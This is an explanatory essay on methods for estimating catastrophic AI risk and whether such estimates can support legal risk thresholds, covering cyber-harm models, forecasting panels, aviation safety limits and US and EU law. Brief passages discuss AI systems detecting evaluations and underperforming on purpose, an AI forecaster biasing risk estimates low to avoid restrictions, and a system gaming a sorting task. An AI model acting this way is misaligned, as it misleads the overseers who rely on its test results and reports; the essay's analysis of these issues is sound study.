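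The top of the simulated range for 2025 is about 200 times the bottom. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and think comparisons are more useful, such as which stage of an attack AI helps with most. Even comparisons need care. In two of the nine scenarios, spying by states and ransomware attacks on large firms, the AI of 2025 seemed to reduce the risk. The AI-simulated experts argued that current tools could mislead skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average all by itself. For quantities, the team used

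average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the lowest value is 0, the most likely is 10 and the highest is 100, the average is about 23. If an estimator keeps the 10 but narrows the range to 5–15, the average falls to 10. Part of the apparent benefit of AI may therefore come from overconfident estimators.

### Networks, bands and underwriters

An earlier proposal, led by Krystal Jackson, is to use a Bayesian network to estimate how likely harm is to cross a risk threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes in which the probability of each item depends on the items that lead to it. Jackson and colleagues compare their proposal with SaferAI's models, which are also Bayesian networks. Their network covers the wider system, including defences, while each SaferAI model follows the steps of a single type of attack.

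Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator wants the chance of AI-assisted attacks causing over $1 billion of damage in a year. There is a 60% chance that a new AI system can find serious software flaws and, separately, a 50% chance that defenders will be slow to fix them. The chance of such damage is 10% if the system can find flaws and defenders are slow, 2% if it can and they are quick, and 1% if it cannot. Overall, that is

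0.6 × 0.5 × 10% + 0.6 × 0.5 × 2% + 0.4 × 1% = 4%

If tests show that the system can find flaws, the figure rises to 6%. If defenders then turn out to be quick, it falls to 2%. With a threshold of 5%, action would be needed after the test result but no longer needed after the news about defenders. SaferAI's cyber models could not show the effect of quick defenders, because they do not yet include defenders' responses to AI.

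The extra detail requires many more probabilities. An item with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 (2¹⁰), and experts would have to supply most of them. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues avoid precise probabilities. Their method, as Murray and colleagues summarise it, places each scenario in a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, and a matrix with ten levels combines the two. The likelihood comes from a short formula:

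P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if there is misuse)

With values of 50%, 10% and 1%, the result is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Because the bands span orders of magnitude, assessors don't have to argue over whether the truth is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 3,000. This coarseness suits the evidence, but a safeguard that halves the risk may leave it in the same band, in which case a regulator would not see the benefit. Errors still multiply. If each of the three probabilities is three times too low, the result is 27 times too low, enough to put it one or more bands below the true value.

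In Wisakanto's method, analysts look for dangers by working through the features of an AI system, such as its knowledge and the tools it can use, instead of starting from familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues think this is systematic but could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry most about catastrophes that nobody has thought of. They propose that one team should write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters should then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. They base this proposal on a terrorism exercise that the US government already requires of insurers. In the exercise's 2024 questionnaire, insurers had to state what they would pay out for a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with even the wind direction specified.

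In the simplest version of their mathematics, catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate and each one costs a random amount. Total losses by time t are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the cost of one of them. The average loss per year is the yearly rate multiplied by the average cost.

If underwriters price three scenarios, a 1-in-100 yearly chance of losing $1 billion, a 1-in-500 chance of losing $10 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50 billion, the total expected loss is $80 million a year. If they then think of a fourth, with a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $200 billion, it adds $100 million a year and more than doubles the total, even though nothing in the world has changed.

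Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently, because someone who has spent weeks on a story may start to find it plausible, and a sceptical underwriter can correct for that. They expect the process to restrain panic as well as complacency. But detail makes a story more convincing and less probable. If underwriters price the exact story, they will leave out similar events, but if they price everything like it, they may count the same event under two stories. Insurers also normally lose money when they get a price badly wrong, whereas the underwriters in this exercise sell no policies and so have no money at risk.

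### Asking for the probability directly

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks forecasters for a final probability and leaves the causal steps to them. Its panel consists of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. One question was about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years.

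In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), through which it asks AI systems a similar question. The table shows the median expert's answers and AIRO's, including figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
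| Experts, with no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's AI systems, with no condition | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The nearer date may matter more for AI policy, because officials can still affect what happens before it.

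Some of the panel's other forecasts will be easier to check. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. The FBI's figure for 2026 will provide some evidence about the experts' judgement, though mostly their judgement about ordinary fraud.

The institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, combined direct forecasting with a benchmark. It surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI systems reached certain scores, such as one matching that of expert teams on a virology problem-solving test. If those yearly chances stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one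 such epidemic would be about 3% without the AI progress and 14% with it.

A regulator can check whether an AI system has reached the test score, but would find the fivefold increase much harder to check, because each expert made a private judgement about all the stages between the score and an epidemic. Under SaferAI's method, experts would judge those stages one at a time.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects probabilities from AI systems every week and publishes the median. Each system searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The four systems at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Their probabilities for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

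AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. Each system forecast the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 assuming a level of AI progress over the next six months that it gave only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. This assumption typically multiplied the forecast by 1.42. Applying that factor to the median forecast raises it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

### Amodei's 25% and the experts' 2%

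When it launched AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute presented the experts' low estimates alongside a 25% estimate from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which it described as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The experts' 2% is the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, so the two estimates cover different events and time periods.

The different dates explain little of the gap. If "the next few decades" means 30 years and the yearly risk is constant, a 25% chance overall implies about 21% by the end of 2050, still ten times the experts' figure. Comparing forecasts of the same event should make the gap larger. Sudden human extinction would also count as the death of a tenth of humanity, the event the experts forecast, so anyone who gives extinction a 25% chance must give that event at least 25%.

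However, the figure comes from a September 2025 Axios story about Amodei's "p(doom)", a loose term for the chance that AI turns out disastrously. Some people use it for extinction alone, while others include futures in which most people survive but permanently lose control over their lives. AIRO has a separate question about such a loss of control. If Amodei meant to include it, he and the experts may disagree less about mass death than one would infer from the numbers. They would have to answer the same written question for their views to be compared.

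The estimated probability can depend more on the size of the event than on the choice of forecaster. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. That is about 30 times the panel's estimated probability of an event that kills a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people.

A median can also hide experts who agree with Amodei. If nine experts say 2% and one says 50%, the median is 2% and the average is 6.8%. A regulator concerned about rare disasters should ask for the full range of answers and how many experts gave each one.

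### Steps that succeed or fail together

Models that multiply the probabilities of an attack's steps are sensitive to how the steps are related. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent and 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together.

Real attacks probably fall in between. Suppose half of all firms have good security, so that each step works 20% of the time, and half have poor security, so that each step works 80% of the time. Each step works 50% of the time on average, but the whole attack succeeds 16% of the time, five times the rate you get by multiplying the averages. Nearly all of those successes are against the firms with poor security.

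AI skill can also link the steps. Jackson and colleagues point out that a system good at one technical part of an attack is likely to be good at others. They say most current models assume independence anyway, partly because the number of possible links grows quickly. Five quantities form 10 pairs, and ten form 45.

SaferAI can reasonably reply that Murray and colleagues asked experts for the chance of each step given that the attack had already got through the previous one. They also asked for separate answers at each level of AI skill, which accounts for some of the links between steps. In the example with two kinds of firm, a careful expert would put the first step at 50%, the second at 68% and the fifth at almost 80%, because an attacker who has got that far has probably found a poorly defended firm. Multiplying the conditional chances for all the steps gives the correct answer of 16%.

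The reply holds only if experts think this way. An expert who pictures a typical firm at every step will give answers that are too low. In the ransomware baseline, the least likely of the nine steps has a 50% chance. If the nine figures describe typical firms, the chance of a complete attack could be as high as 50%, and the yearly harm as high as $800 million instead of $102 million. A regulator could test for this by asking a second group of experts for the chance of the whole attack and comparing the two answers.

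### Test scores as evidence of harm

Both SaferAI's models and the 2025 biological study use benchmark scores to judge how dangerous an AI system is. Benchmarks are convenient because anyone can rerun them on a new system. But Jackson and colleagues regard the scores as evidence that a capability exists, not as evidence of how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow.

Some of the links in the ransomware model are weak. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of technical puzzles, to estimate how AI would affect the size of ransoms, although a ransom depends largely on what the victim can afford. The team accepts that neither of its two benchmarks suits this purpose well. Its human experts disagreed about whether an AI system that was good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

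AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, quoted OpenAI's finding that its new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. If a system did badly on purpose, the risk estimate would be too low. In the ransomware table, if a system that could solve every task performed only as well as the best AI of 2025, the estimated harm would fall from about $590 million to $260 million.

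Murray and colleagues agree that a controlled trial, in which some people have AI help and others don't, would be better evidence, but they argue that such trials are expensive and sometimes impossible, since no researcher can recruit a state's spies to attack real targets. Trials also measure only the AI systems that exist at the time. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams pretending to be terrorists planned a biological attack, and AI made little difference to their plans. That result was useful in 2024 but provides little evidence about the much stronger systems of late 2026. Experts can use a benchmark to estimate the effect of a system that nobody has built yet, which is an advantage if the link between scores and harm holds.

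Records of real attacks are another possible source. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 incidents involving AI. They identified the stages that take up at least a tenth of an attacker's resources and measured how much AI reduces the resources each stage needs. Such records are closer to what criminals do, but they include only the attacks that someone noticed.

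### Scenarios that nobody modelled

SaferAI's nine scenarios cover part of cybercrime, which is only one type of AI risk. Jackson and colleagues report a view from their workshop that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, because they leave so much out. A lower bound can show that a risk is large enough to act on, but not that a system is safe.

SaferAI's figures may not even be a lower bound, because they could be too high for the attacks they cover. SaferAI assumed that criminals have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not improve. Two scenarios can also count the same damage twice, for example if one covers thieves who sell passwords and another covers the ransomware gangs who buy them.

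The modellers defend the assumption about access by pointing out that determined users can still get around most safeguards. They suggest multiplying the extra harm from AI by the probability of getting full access once safeguards improve. If only 30% of would-be attackers got through, for instance, that harm would fall by 70%. They also forecast that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders, and a regulator could ask to see the result if that forecast is wrong.

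### AI systems that estimate AI risk

AI estimators are appealing because they are cheap and fast, and because few people are experts in both AI and biological or cyber attacks. Murray and colleagues argue that AI systems would be useful even if they only matched human forecasters, because they could produce far more estimates for the same money. The institute behind AIRO says an AI system matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting test.

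This is good evidence that AI systems can forecast the kinds of events on the test. It is much weaker evidence that they can forecast catastrophes in 2050, because nobody can score a forecast, whether from an AI system or a human superforecaster, until its date has passed.

AIRO's four forecasters are also less independent than they look. They come from two companies, have probably learned from much of the same text and can read the same web pages, perhaps including the expert panel's published forecasts. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, averaging all four is about as informative as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) shows that the overlap can extend to the analysis. Its author asked AI systems about the risk from AI and had another, Claude Opus 5.5, help analyse the answers and write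 the paper. The author checked the results and published the raw responses so that others can check them too.

Jackson and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that a capable system could recognise what an estimate is for and bias its answer accordingly. A system with a reason to avoid restrictions might give low estimates, with explanations that sound as sensible as honest ones. The researchers don't think this rules out AI estimates, but they want people to oversee the estimates and test them against outside evidence.

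In the ransomware scenario, human and AI-simulated experts answered the same questions. They agreed closely on probabilities, which gives some support for using AI estimates of probabilities in the other eight scenarios. But their estimates of quantities differed, which is a reason to distrust the AI's totals in those eight scenarios. Those totals may well be too low. The only human check on the AI's uplift estimates for the eight scenarios was one expert's review for implausible values.

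## Whether AI risk estimates can support legal thresholds

A risk estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still help a regulator see which stage of an attack to defend against. The same error matters much more if a law bans the release of any AI system above a fixed level of risk, because it can put a dangerous system under the limit or a harmless one over it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

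### The argument against extinction estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government that bases a restriction on a probability must be able to explain where the probability came from. They examine the ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic and conclude that none of them works for extinction.

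In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply published by Lawfare, Tokson (2024) objects that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. He is right if the principle requires every reasonable person to accept the belief behind a law. But his objection does not defeat the more modest demand that officials explain their numbers.

One way to justify a probability is to count similar cases. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Someone always has to choose the class, but in car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control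 of it.

Tokson proposes splitting the unprecedented event into parts that have precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go. Some AI systems have done things their developers didn't want, such as one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. A forecaster can use such cases to estimate the probability of each part, then multiply the probabilities.

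These precedents show that each part is possible, but they barely constrain the probabilities. Suppose one forecaster puts the chances of superhuman AI, of its goals conflicting with ours, and of extinction as a result at 50%, 5% and 1%, and another puts them at 90%, 50% and 50%. Multiplying each set gives overall risks of 0.025% and 22.5%, a 900-fold difference, and Tokson's list rules out neither.

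A forecaster could instead use a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts, which they can use to estimate how often large ones happen. They can also calculate from physics what size would be disastrous. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates don't help predict whether people would lose control of it.

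Tokson offers no theory and argues that regulators can act without one, as they have on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He accepts that AI is more uncertain than any of these. His examples are good evidence that governments may act before they can calculate a risk precisely, but weaker evidence that they should use the extinction figures, since climate scientists and epidemiologists at least agree on the basic mechanism.

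The last resort is to trust forecasters who have been right before. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers cannot use past scores to decide which group to believe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. An evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that this forecaster would score worse under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

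Those totals are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of noise. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under the first rule. If every question was about an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. So an evaluator can catch people who exaggerate rare risks when there are many similar rare risks to ask about, such as failures of individual dams. The objection about track records depends mostly on human extinction having no such reference class.

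Tokson relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. He does not discuss scoring such estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust these surveys because of who responds, and because people often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside biases that might lower the estimates, arguing that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has the burden of proof.

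But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader commented under the essay, the uncertainty they describe makes that claim hard to support too. Their practical advice is more cautious, favoring policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Tokson would choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which also requires no precise probability.

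### Extinction and yearly cyber losses

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives another reason why an extinction probability would make a poor legal limit, which is that a single probability doesn't separate randomness from ignorance. He proposes reporting how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe, which he calls Belief, and how far the evidence against a catastrophe still leaves it possible, which he calls Plausibility. Two experts could both say 25% on very different evidence. One might have strong evidence on both sides, with 25% of the weight for catastrophe and 75% against. The other might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% of the weight for catastrophe, 0.3% against and 99.6% assigned to ignorance. The second expert also arrives at 25% because 0.1% is a quarter of the 0.4% not assigned to ignorance.

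Suppose a law set the limit at 1%. Both experts' probabilities are far above it, but the second expert's Belief is only 0.1%, while the Plausibility is 99.7%. Before applying the limit, a court would have to know whether the legislature meant probability, Belief or Plausibility.

These objections apply more strongly to some AI risk estimates than to others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects, because a forecaster's good record on such questions is evidence of skill at them. Lohn notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for statistical analysis.

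| | Human extinction from AI | Yearly losses from cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | None | Many, with annual totals |
| Theory | No agreed account of how people would lose control | Known stages of attack, some of which researchers can test |
| Checking a forecast | Impossible if the event happens, and a wait of decades if it does not | Once a year |

Even so, a yearly total does not show how much of the loss AI caused. The disasters that legislators have in mind usually fall between the two columns. Cyberattacks that cause over $1 billion of damage are rare, but the White House estimated that NotPetya, a Russian attack in 2017, caused about $10 billion. Anyone estimating the risk of such an event has a few precedents to use, but AI did not carry out the attack in any of them.

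### Aviation's one in a billion

A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk at which a rule requires action. In US aviation, for example, any system failure that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable" under a rule that the Federal Aviation Administration revised in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The agency's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), interprets this as odds of about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit applies separately to each type of catastrophic failure, so the total risk for an aircraft can be higher.

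British regulators worked out the number for Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit therefore combines an accident record with two rough assumptions. It is useful because engineers can check whether a design meets it. They have to check indirectly, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take over 300 years to fly a billion hours.

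Engineers instead test the parts and calculate the failure rate of the whole system. Suppose a control system fails only if three independent units fail in the same hour, and each unit fails once in 1,000 hours, a rate that a laboratory can easily measure. The whole system then fails once in a billion hours. This calculation holds only if the units fail independently. If a single leak could disable all three units once in a million hours, the true rate would be about 1,000 times the limit. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to search for common causes, for example by checking what else is in the same part of the aircraft.

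The agency also does not rely on the calculation alone. With narrow exceptions, it bars designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, because manufacturers have to assume that single failures will happen. Meeting the numerical limit is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can occur. Where manufacturers cannot confirm an important assumption, they have to add a safety margin or show that the conclusion does not depend on that assumption.

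These checks can fail. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction in software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people and showed that the assumption was wrong. In its current guidance, the FAA takes the view that nobody can yet usefully calculate the probability of crew error, and it calls on manufacturers to verify that crews can do what the analysis assumes.

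Estimates of AI misuse have much less to support them. Unlike hydraulic pumps, the steps of a cyberattack do not have stable failure rates, and a more skilled AI system can make every step easier at once. The FAA's list of outside events for manufacturers to consider includes lightning and bird strikes but not sabotage or other deliberate acts, which are most of what a model of AI misuse has to cover.

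### Using a risk threshold without obeying it

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think risk thresholds can be useful for AI if nobody treats them as strict rules. They compare risk thresholds with two kinds of limit that are easier to apply. A compute threshold is based on how much computation a developer used to train a model. Training compute is simple to measure but a poor guide to danger, so they would use this threshold only to pick out models that need a closer look. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as guiding a novice through producing a weapon.

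One proposal is to decide first how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then use a risk model to find the capabilities at which an AI system would exceed that level, and developers would base their decisions mostly on tests for those capabilities. A risk estimate above the acceptable level could also trigger a warning to the company's board or the regulator, or another round of testing, but it would not automatically block a release.

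SaferAI's ransomware scenario shows how a regulator could derive a capability threshold from a risk estimate, and how that threshold could be wrong. In the scenario, the best AI of October 2025 raised yearly harm from about $100 million to about $260 million. Suppose a regulator capped the harm AI may add at $200 million a year. The 2025 system adds about $160 million, so the regulator would set the capability threshold above that system's test scores. But those figures came from AI-simulated experts, and the human experts expected far larger increases. If the true increase is twice the estimate, about $320 million, the 2025 system was already over the limit.

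Koessler and colleagues regard the unreliability of risk estimates as the main argument against risk thresholds. They also expect thresholds to tempt companies to produce low estimates, and suggest having different assessors judge different steps of the estimate so that no one can easily skew the overall result. In favour of thresholds, they argue that a company that sets an acceptable level of risk in advance will find it harder to call a result acceptable after seeing it. A common unit such as expected deaths would also help a company avoid spending heavily on a small biological risk while neglecting a larger cyber risk.

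The scope of a threshold matters as much as the number. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If AI developers could choose their own categories, they could divide one large risk into ten small ones and meet the limit on each. Under a limit on added risk, rival developers could each argue that their product adds little because the other's is already as dangerous.

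Other industries offer little guidance on what level of risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Those limits reflect different judgements about benefits, costs and caution, and an AI regulator would have to make its own.

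### Who sets the limit

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) worry in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers are themselves deciding how much risk is acceptable. They appeal to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should only estimate the risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept.

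Khlaaf and Myers West's main example of a borrowed term is the safety case. In established industries, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and meets a limit that has already been set. They criticise Google DeepMind for using the term for a process that produces its own targets. They also object to developers who promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the phrase or giving a probability. Borrowed terms can lead officials to think that an AI system has met the standards set for a nuclear plant.

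At the strictest of the four reliability levels that engineers use for protective systems, a system may fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed. To be 95% confident that a system meets this level, testers would need to see about 30,000 successes in a row. A developer could test a filter for weapons questions this way, but the result would apply only to questions like those in the test, and attackers would look for different ones.

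Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI. Their case is strongest there because a system that selects targets has a defined job it can be tested on. It is harder to see how their standards would apply to a general-purpose assistant whose uses nobody can list. They also accuse people concerned with "AI safety" of using existential risk to justify faster adoption of AI, but this doesn't fit Tokson, who uses it to argue for regulation. Like Koessler and colleagues, they consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommend capability tests partly because risk estimates are still poor. The danger is that these tests become permanent and nobody outside the companies ever decides how much risk is acceptable.

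### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Measure 3.3 of the code's safety chapter calls for risk modelling, and Measure 3.4 calls for an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. Both require methods that are at least "state of the art", the phrase that Jackson and colleagues found undefined. The estimate may be a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate". Developers must also define risk tiers for deciding what is acceptable, and they define these mainly by capability. A developer can therefore follow the code without giving a numerical probability.

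California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a more specific definition of the harm. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that one of the most advanced models will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
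- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess these risks and what capability thresholds they use. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new model. Developers choose the method and the thresholds themselves.

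SB 53 specifies how severe a harm must be but not how likely. One developer could take "material" to mean a 1-in-100 chance and another a 1-in-100,000 chance. The aviation term "extremely improbable" is just as vague on its own, but the FAA's guidance attaches a number to it. California will have to settle many such details, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect its choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

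New York came closer to a legal risk threshold. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but it did not specify what probability was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, with duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The revised law is due to take effect in January 2027. The original ban would have given courts a reason to work out what level of risk is unreasonable, which a duty to publish a safety plan mostly does not.

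CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists risk assessment among four requirements that recur in US state bills and international rules, but Congress has not passed a comparable law. Dario Amodei has twice proposed one this year. According to Quartz (2026), the version Anthropic published in June would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. It calls for independent testing for four dangers: biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. It would also let the government block or delay a release.

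The November proposal, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), adds evaluators inside the companies and a power to block risky training, alongside mandatory risk assessments. Someone would have to decide when a risk is high enough to use that power. Amodei writes that good choices can make AI's risks "very small". That is a reasonable aim, but "very small", like "material", needs a more exact definition before a court can enforce it.

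Amodei also argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, a single probability of doom, including Amodei's own 25%, is the wrong basis for a legal threshold. An official deciding whether to stop a training run needs to estimate the risk if the run continues and the risk if it stops, including the chance that a less careful company does the same work.

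The proposal has had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Its chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But the White House may resist any bill they pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Which legal uses need an absolute number

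Legislators can use risk estimates for several purposes, and most of them do not require an accurate probability of catastrophe.

| Legal use | What the estimate must get right |
|---|---|
| Banning systems above a fixed level of risk | The absolute number |
| Setting an insurance premium | The absolute number |
| Deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost | Whether the harm is above a break-even point |
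| Choosing which safeguards to require, or which systems to inspect first | The ranking |
| Requiring a new version to be no riskier than the old one | The direction of change |
| Requiring developers to publish their assessments | The scenarios and reasoning |

A model can rank safeguards correctly even when its estimates of harm are far off. If it overstates the harm from every kind of attack by a factor of five, the safeguard that prevents the most harm still ranks first. The ranking becomes unreliable when the error affects some attacks more than others, for example because the model leaves out how defenders would respond to one of them.

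Developers can also estimate fairly easily whether risk rose or fell between two versions if they use the same risk model and assumptions for both. But a rule based on that comparison needs a fixed starting point. If regulators compare each version only with the last one and ignore 5% increases as too small to measure, ten releases can raise the risk by 63%.

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and would prevent half the harm from a type of attack. It passes a break-even test if the expected harm without it is above $400 million a year. If all the credible estimates lie between $1 billion and $5 billion, officials can require the safeguard without settling which estimate is right. But if the estimates range from $9 million to $1.7 billion, as SaferAI's did for ransomware, officials have to decide whether the expected harm is above $400 million.

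Insurers need an absolute estimate of risk to set premiums, and Carpenter would have the government start by asking them to price AI disasters. A wrong price is costly, but insurers can correct it as claims come in, at least for common kinds of loss. A ban based on a fixed probability is harder to defend. An estimate that is too low could let a catastrophe happen, and one that is too high could keep a valuable product off the market for years. The regulator might never find out which mistake it had made. Current estimates are not good enough to support such a ban, and estimates of extinction risk may never be.

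Legislators can impose strict duties without a numerical risk estimate. The FAA does this for emergency exits and cabin lighting. Because so many different events can lead to an evacuation, the agency does not think anyone can determine their probability. It instead requires particular design features or proof that the equipment works. An AI law could similarly require any developer whose system shows dangerous capabilities in testing to protect the model from theft and let outsiders try to break its safeguards before release.

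## Choosing a policy when probabilities are disputed

Legislators who disagree about the chance of an AI disaster still have to choose a policy, because keeping the current law also has consequences. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this choice. Two officials who accept the same facts can reach opposite conclusions if they use different rules.

Suppose a government is choosing between no new rules for AI, staged rules that get stricter as AI systems become more capable, and a ban on the most advanced systems. Its analysts consider three futures, in which unregulated AI would be benign, moderately harmful or severely harmful. The table uses invented numbers to show the loss to society for each policy in each future, in billions of dollars a year. The loss includes the harm AI does, the cost of complying with the policy and the benefits people miss because of it.

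| Policy | Benign | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| Staged rules | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Ban | 50 | 50 | 50 |

### Expected loss, worst loss and regret

The most familiar rule is to choose the policy with the lowest expected loss, which is the average of its losses weighted by the probability of each future:

expected loss = sum over all futures of (probability × loss)

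An optimistic official might give the three futures chances of 90%, 9% and 1%. The expected loss with no new rules is then 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 40 + 0.01 × 200 = 5.6, the lowest for any of the three policies. A more worried official, who puts the chances at 50%, 30% and 20%, gets an expected loss of 52 with no new rules and 23 with staged rules.

The mathematician Abraham Wald studied a rule called minimax loss, which doesn't require probabilities. An official finds the largest loss each policy could lead to and chooses the policy whose largest loss is smallest. In this example, that policy is the ban, because its loss is never more than 50. Tokson's advice to pick the AI policy with the least bad worst outcome is a version of this rule.

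Minimax regret also needs no probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage is usually credited with it, and the original source is *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best choice for the future that arrives:

regret = loss from the chosen policy − smallest loss any policy would have given in that future

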